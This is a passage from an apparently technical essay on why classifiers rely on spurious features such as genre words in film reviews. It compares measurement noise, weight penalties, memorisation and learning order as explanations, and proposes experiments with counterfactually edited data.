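Counterfactual edits break the link between "horror" and the label, which should help whether the classifier relied on the word because of noise or for some other reason. A gain from CAD is therefore evidence that the classifier relied on spurious features, but even with perfect edits it does not show that noise was the cause.

In the running example, measurement noise with a variance of 1 in both features produces weights of 0.625 on the causal feature and 0.125 on the spurious one. The anticausal version produces the same weights without measurement noise, and so does a penalty on large weights, even when the features are measured exactly and cause the label. Complete edits change the weights to 0.67 and 0 in all three cases, so comparing the weights before and after the edits cannot show why the model relied on the spurious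 feature.

### A penalty on large weights

Ridge regression, a simple form of regularisation, finds the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty usually improves predictions on new data from the same source, because it makes the weights depend less on random errors in the training labels.

In the running example, with unlimited data and no measurement noise, the conditions for the weights become:

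(2 + λ)w₁ + w₂ = 2

w₁ + (2 + λ)w₂ = 1

With λ = 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Adding noise with variance λ to both features would change the equations in exactly the same way, because it would also add λ to each variance and leave the covariances unchanged.

The spurious feature gets some weight because it lets the regression use smaller weights overall. With only the causal feature, the best weight would be 0.67, and the error and the penalty would total 0.667 (leaving out the label's own variation). Moving a little weight to the spurious feature reduces the total to 0.625.

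In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse regressions with many features, where the label depends only on the causal ones. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they combine those of one example with unrelated causal features and take the covariance between the model's prediction and the first example's label. For film reviews, this would mean combining the genre words of one review with the opinion words of another, picked at random. If the predictions still rise and fall with the first review's label, the model is using genre. In the running example, this covariance equals the spurious weight.

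Without a penalty, the covariance averages zero over the random label errors, as long as the examples determine the weights uniquely. A small sample can still give genre some weight, but only by chance. A ridge penalty creates a systematic link, even though every causal feature is exact.

Choosing the penalty that gives the lowest in-domain error does not avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the spurious link is still growing at this penalty as the penalty increases, if the causal features are uncorrelated and have equal variances and there are enough examples per feature. In their simulation with normally distributed data, in-domain error was still falling at a penalty of about 0.1, while the spurious link kept growing until the penalty reached about 1. The theorem does not strictly cover the SVM trained on film reviews, because a few thousand reviews contain many thousands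 of distinct words.

The scale of the features also affects how much a model relies on them. If the spurious feature in the running example were recorded in units that made its values ten times larger, it would need only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so the penalty would barely reduce that weight. Converted back to the original units, the weights would be 0.60 and 0.20, the same as with noise of variance 1 in the causal feature alone. A common genre word could have a similar advantage over rare opinion words such as "wretched", although the SVM's features would partly offset this because they weight words by rarity.

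Bombari and Mondelli find a related effect in photographs of boats and trucks. A blue background is an easy cue partly because its pixels vary together, which concentrates the variation in a few directions. When the researchers spread that variation more evenly, a regression with the same penalty relied less on the background.

### Whether a penalty is a form of noise

Kaushik and colleagues base the noise account on an analogy between learning from a finite sample and observing features with noise. In unpenalised regression, however, a finite sample makes the weights less certain but does not, on average, move weight to the spurious feature. This is a problem for the simplest version of the analogy.

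A finite sample does act like noise when combined with a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli show that a penalty of λ on a limited sample acts, on average, like a larger penalty τ with unlimited data. For a regression with many independent copies of the running example's two features and λ = 1, their formula gives τ = 1.38 with two training examples per feature and 1.03 with twenty. A smaller sample therefore adds to the apparent noise, but the part that comes from the penalty itself would remain even with unlimited data.

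This supports the noise account's arithmetic but attributes the reliance to a different cause. The features are measured accurately, so with plentiful data, reducing the penalty would restore the weights to 1 and 0. If the features were measured with noise, the model would still rely on the spurious one. The penalty also acts on both features, whereas under the noise account, the model relies heavily on the spurious feature only if the causal feature is the noisier one.

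The SVM learns no representation that could be imprecise, and SVMs normally include a penalty, so a penalty is the more natural explanation in its case. No one appears to have tested whether the SVM's gain from CAD depends on the penalty.

The two causes also affect errors differently. With a penalty of 1 and exact features, CAD lowers the running example's error from 0.30 to 0.22 when the spurious link vanishes and raises in-domain error from 0.219 to 0.222, so the gain is about 21 times the loss. With noise of variance 1 in both features, the gain (0.036) is slightly smaller than the loss (0.042).

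Noise and regularisation together could therefore explain why the SVM and BERT gained more on Yelp and Amazon than they lost on IMDb, but noise alone could also explain this if some of the spurious links reversed.

### Penalties in larger models

Models with far more parameters than training examples can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when they weren't. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-feature models, which pass the input through a large layer of fixed random weights and train only the layer after it. Without a penalty, such a model makes nearly the same predictions as a ridge regression whose penalty is proportional to the number of input features divided by the number of examples.

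The size of this hidden penalty also depends on the function the layer applies to its inputs. In a simulation with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, tanh, a common choice, produced a penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious features. A function closer to a straight line produced a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Ordinary two-layer networks trained on images also relied on spurious features with almost no explicit penalty.

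In deeper networks, an explicit penalty may have the opposite effect. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, varied weight decay, which also penalises large weights, in networks pretrained on photographs. In the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the network classifies least accurately, was about 5 points lower without weight decay than with the best setting.

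That network had nevertheless learned the causal features well. After the researchers refitted its last layer on data without the spurious link, it scored higher than any of the networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay had mainly changed how much the last layer used each feature. We therefore cannot use the ridge result to predict the direction of the effect in a network such as BERT.

### Memorising the exceptions

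A model with enough parameters can fit every training example, including those it would otherwise get wrong, by memorising random details that occur in only one example. Sagawa and colleagues argue that such models tend to learn solutions that require little memorisation, and that this can lead them to rely on a spurious feature.

Suppose that genre matches the label in 900 of 1,000 reviews, and that the opinion words alone would classify 84% correctly. A model based on genre has to memorise 100 exceptions, while a model based on opinion has to memorise about 160. If the opinion words were right 98% of the time, the opinion model would have only about 20 exceptions to memorise, fewer than the genre model. The actual calculation also counts examples that a model classifies correctly by a narrow margin, but the comparison works the same way.

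Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many extra features that contain only noise. Training selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training data. This sum grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses only a noisy causal feature. When the exceptions are rare enough and the spurious feature is much less noisy, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst-affected group. The proof assumes that exceptions make up no more than one example in 2,001, so it requires a far stronger link than the one between "horror" and bad reviews.

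Relative noise is therefore part of this explanation, but the variance in these simulations could represent different ways of expressing the same opinion just as well as measurement noise. The researchers varied the noise in the spurious features and held the noise in the causal ones fixed. They also acknowledge that a precise but complicated causal feature might lead a model to rely on spurious features, in which case noise would play no part in the explanation.

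Larger models mainly add the capacity to fit the exceptions without learning from them. This matters most when researchers give the exceptions extra weight in training, because a large model can still memorise them. With the extra weight, worst-group error in the hair-colour task was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for the largest. Without it, the error was above 50% at every size.

Size is thus unlikely to explain why the original-only baseline, which also receives ordinary training, relies on spurious features. Edits should still reduce that reliance, because genre predicts the wrong label for exactly half of the reviews in a set of complete pairs. In the example with 1,000 reviews, a model that relied on genre would have to memorise 500 of them.

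Sagawa and colleagues balanced their data in a similar way, by discarding examples until all groups were the same size. This left only 3.4% of the hair-colour data, yet a large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Balancing the data can therefore help even when it doesn't make the causal features more precise.

### Learning the easier feature first

A network can prefer a spurious feature even without noise. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on lists of +1s and −1s. In their main experiments, the label was the product of ten of these values, so the causal feature determined it without error. The spurious feature was the product of four other values and matched the label in 90% of examples.

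The networks learned the spurious feature first. At the start of training, each additional input in a product weakens the signal for learning that product by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the total number of inputs. The spurious feature, a product of four inputs, therefore has a much stronger signal, although it is the less accurate predictor.

Once a network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the causal one more slowly. A network that uses only the spurious feature gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in the 90% of examples where the feature matches, and 0.1 in the rest. The training signal from each example is proportional to the remaining gap, which is 0.1 or 0.9. The average signal for the causal feature is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 in a network that has learned nothing. If the spurious feature matches in a share p of examples, the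 signal falls to 4p(1 − p) of its original strength:

| Share of examples in which the spurious feature matches | Remaining signal for the causal feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |

Complete edits reduce the share to 50%, which prevents the slowdown. They could therefore produce a gain even if every causal feature were free of noise.

With unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the causal feature perfectly, even when the spurious one matched in 99% of cases. When data are limited, the delay can prevent networks from ever learning the causal feature well, as happened in many runs of one experiment with 20,000 examples. Qiu and colleagues also found that networks kept the spurious feature after learning the causal one, and that regularisation did not remove it.

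*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives a proof for a simpler causal rule, whether two inputs differ. The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors and that exceptions to the spurious link become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When trained on about as much data as it would need to learn the causal rule alone, the network approaches 100% accuracy where the spurious feature matches the label and 0% where it does not. In simulations with more exceptions, the network learned the rule later in training.

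A difference in strength can have the same effect as a difference in complexity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simple model in which training initially favours the spurious feature only if its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds that of the causal feature. If α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the causal feature when α is 90%, and no strength is enough when α is 50%.

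*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the role of sample size by treating learning as compression. A learner adopts a more complex rule only when the rule's better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. Suppose a genre rule takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while an opinion rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. The opinion rule saves about 0.39 bits more per review than the genre rule, so the learner adopts it after about 5,100 reviews. Complete edits make the genre rule useless, so the learner then adopts the opinion rule after about 2,200. More data do not always help, because a large sample can also lead the learner to adopt a complicated cue that is unreliable.

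The evidence from film reviews does not clearly support this explanation either. Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on images were less sensitive to spurious features than networks trained from random weights. If the same were true for text, BERT should have gained less from CAD than the BiLSTM did, but it did not.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows how each change should affect reliance on the spurious feature when a model trains on unedited data. The gain from complete edits should usually move in the same direction. P marks a mathematically proven result, T an experimental result, and I an untested inference. The proofs and experiments concern simplified models or images, not CAD.

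| Change | Measurement noise | Penalty on weights | Memorisation | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More noise in the causal feature | Rises from zero in the causal setting (P) | Rises, but starts above zero (I) | Rises (I) | Present without noise (P, T) |
| More training data | No change if the noise is fixed; falls if better learning reduces it (I) | Falls, but not to zero if the penalty is fixed (I) | Falls once the model can no longer memorise every exception (I) | Usually falls (T) |
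| Stronger regularisation | Present even without a penalty (P) | Rises from zero, then falls (P); may fall in deep networks (T) | Little change in ordinary training (T) | Spurious feature persists (T) |
| Larger model | No change if the noise is fixed (I) | Very wide models act as if penalised (P) | High at every size in ordinary training; rises if exceptions have extra weight (T) | May fall if a small network lacks room for both features (I) |
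| Simpler spurious feature | No change at equal noise (I) | Rises if its variation is concentrated in fewer directions (T) | No change at equal noise (I) | Rises (T) |

Adding noise to the causal features and measuring the gain from edits would not separate all of these explanations, because a growing gain would be consistent with measurement noise, a penalty or memorisation. Checking whether any gain remains without noise would be more informative, but nobody can remove unknown noise from real reviews.

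Researchers could get around this by keeping the words of real reviews and generating new labels. They might choose a few hundred words, calculate each label from the opinion words among them, and add some random error. The features would then be exact and would cause the label. About 3,400 reviews would also be enough to fit a regression without a penalty. They could then add noise and a penalty separately, and compare edited pairs with an equal number of unedited reviews.

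The running example predicts these changes in squared error from complete edits:

| Noise variance in the causal feature | Penalty | In-domain | Spurious link vanishes | Spurious link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.067 | −0.053 | −0.253 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.003 | −0.075 | −0.184 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.081 | −0.085 | −0.316 |

This would show how much each cause can contribute, but not how much it contributed to the original gains. To study those gains, researchers could retrain the SVM on the existing reviews with a range of penalties. If the gain from CAD changed greatly with the penalty, measurement noise alone could not explain it. If the gain persisted at very small penalties, that would not prove that noise was responsible, because a model with more words than reviews can rely on spurious features even without noise or an explicit penalty.

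Changing the training method could help to identify effects of learning order in neural networks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports an experiment with handwritten digits and an added pixel as a spurious feature. Making the pixel brighter made it more dominant without changing the digits. Muon, a method that learns features at more even rates, performed worse than standard training (SGD) when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright. In a linear regression with a unique solution, any method that reaches the minimum gives the same weights. So if the gain from CAD depended strongly on the training method or the length of training, noise would be an incomplete explanation.

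To test whether a network had already learned the causal features before it saw any edits, researchers could also train BERT on original reviews, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on CAD. If this produced most of the usual gain, BERT must already have represented the opinions well enough but given them too little weight. A much smaller gain would suggest that the edits had also improved the representation, which might happen if genre had slowed BERT in learning to represent opinions.

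Izmailov and colleagues did something similar with image and text classifiers, using balanced data instead of edits. On the Waterbirds photographs, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, so the network had learned far more about the birds than its original predictions showed.

The remaining errors give a rough check on whether noise could have caused the original reliance on the background. Suppose a classifier using only the bird features is right 91% of the time, the noise in those features is normally distributed, and the background matches the label in 95% of training images. Ignoring the unequal class sizes, a classifier that combined the bird features and background optimally for the training data would be right only about 60% of the time when the background was misleading. Imprecise features alone could therefore explain the network's original accuracy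 of 68.8%. Other causes remain possible, and the 9% of errors may come from ambiguous photographs as well as faults in the representation.
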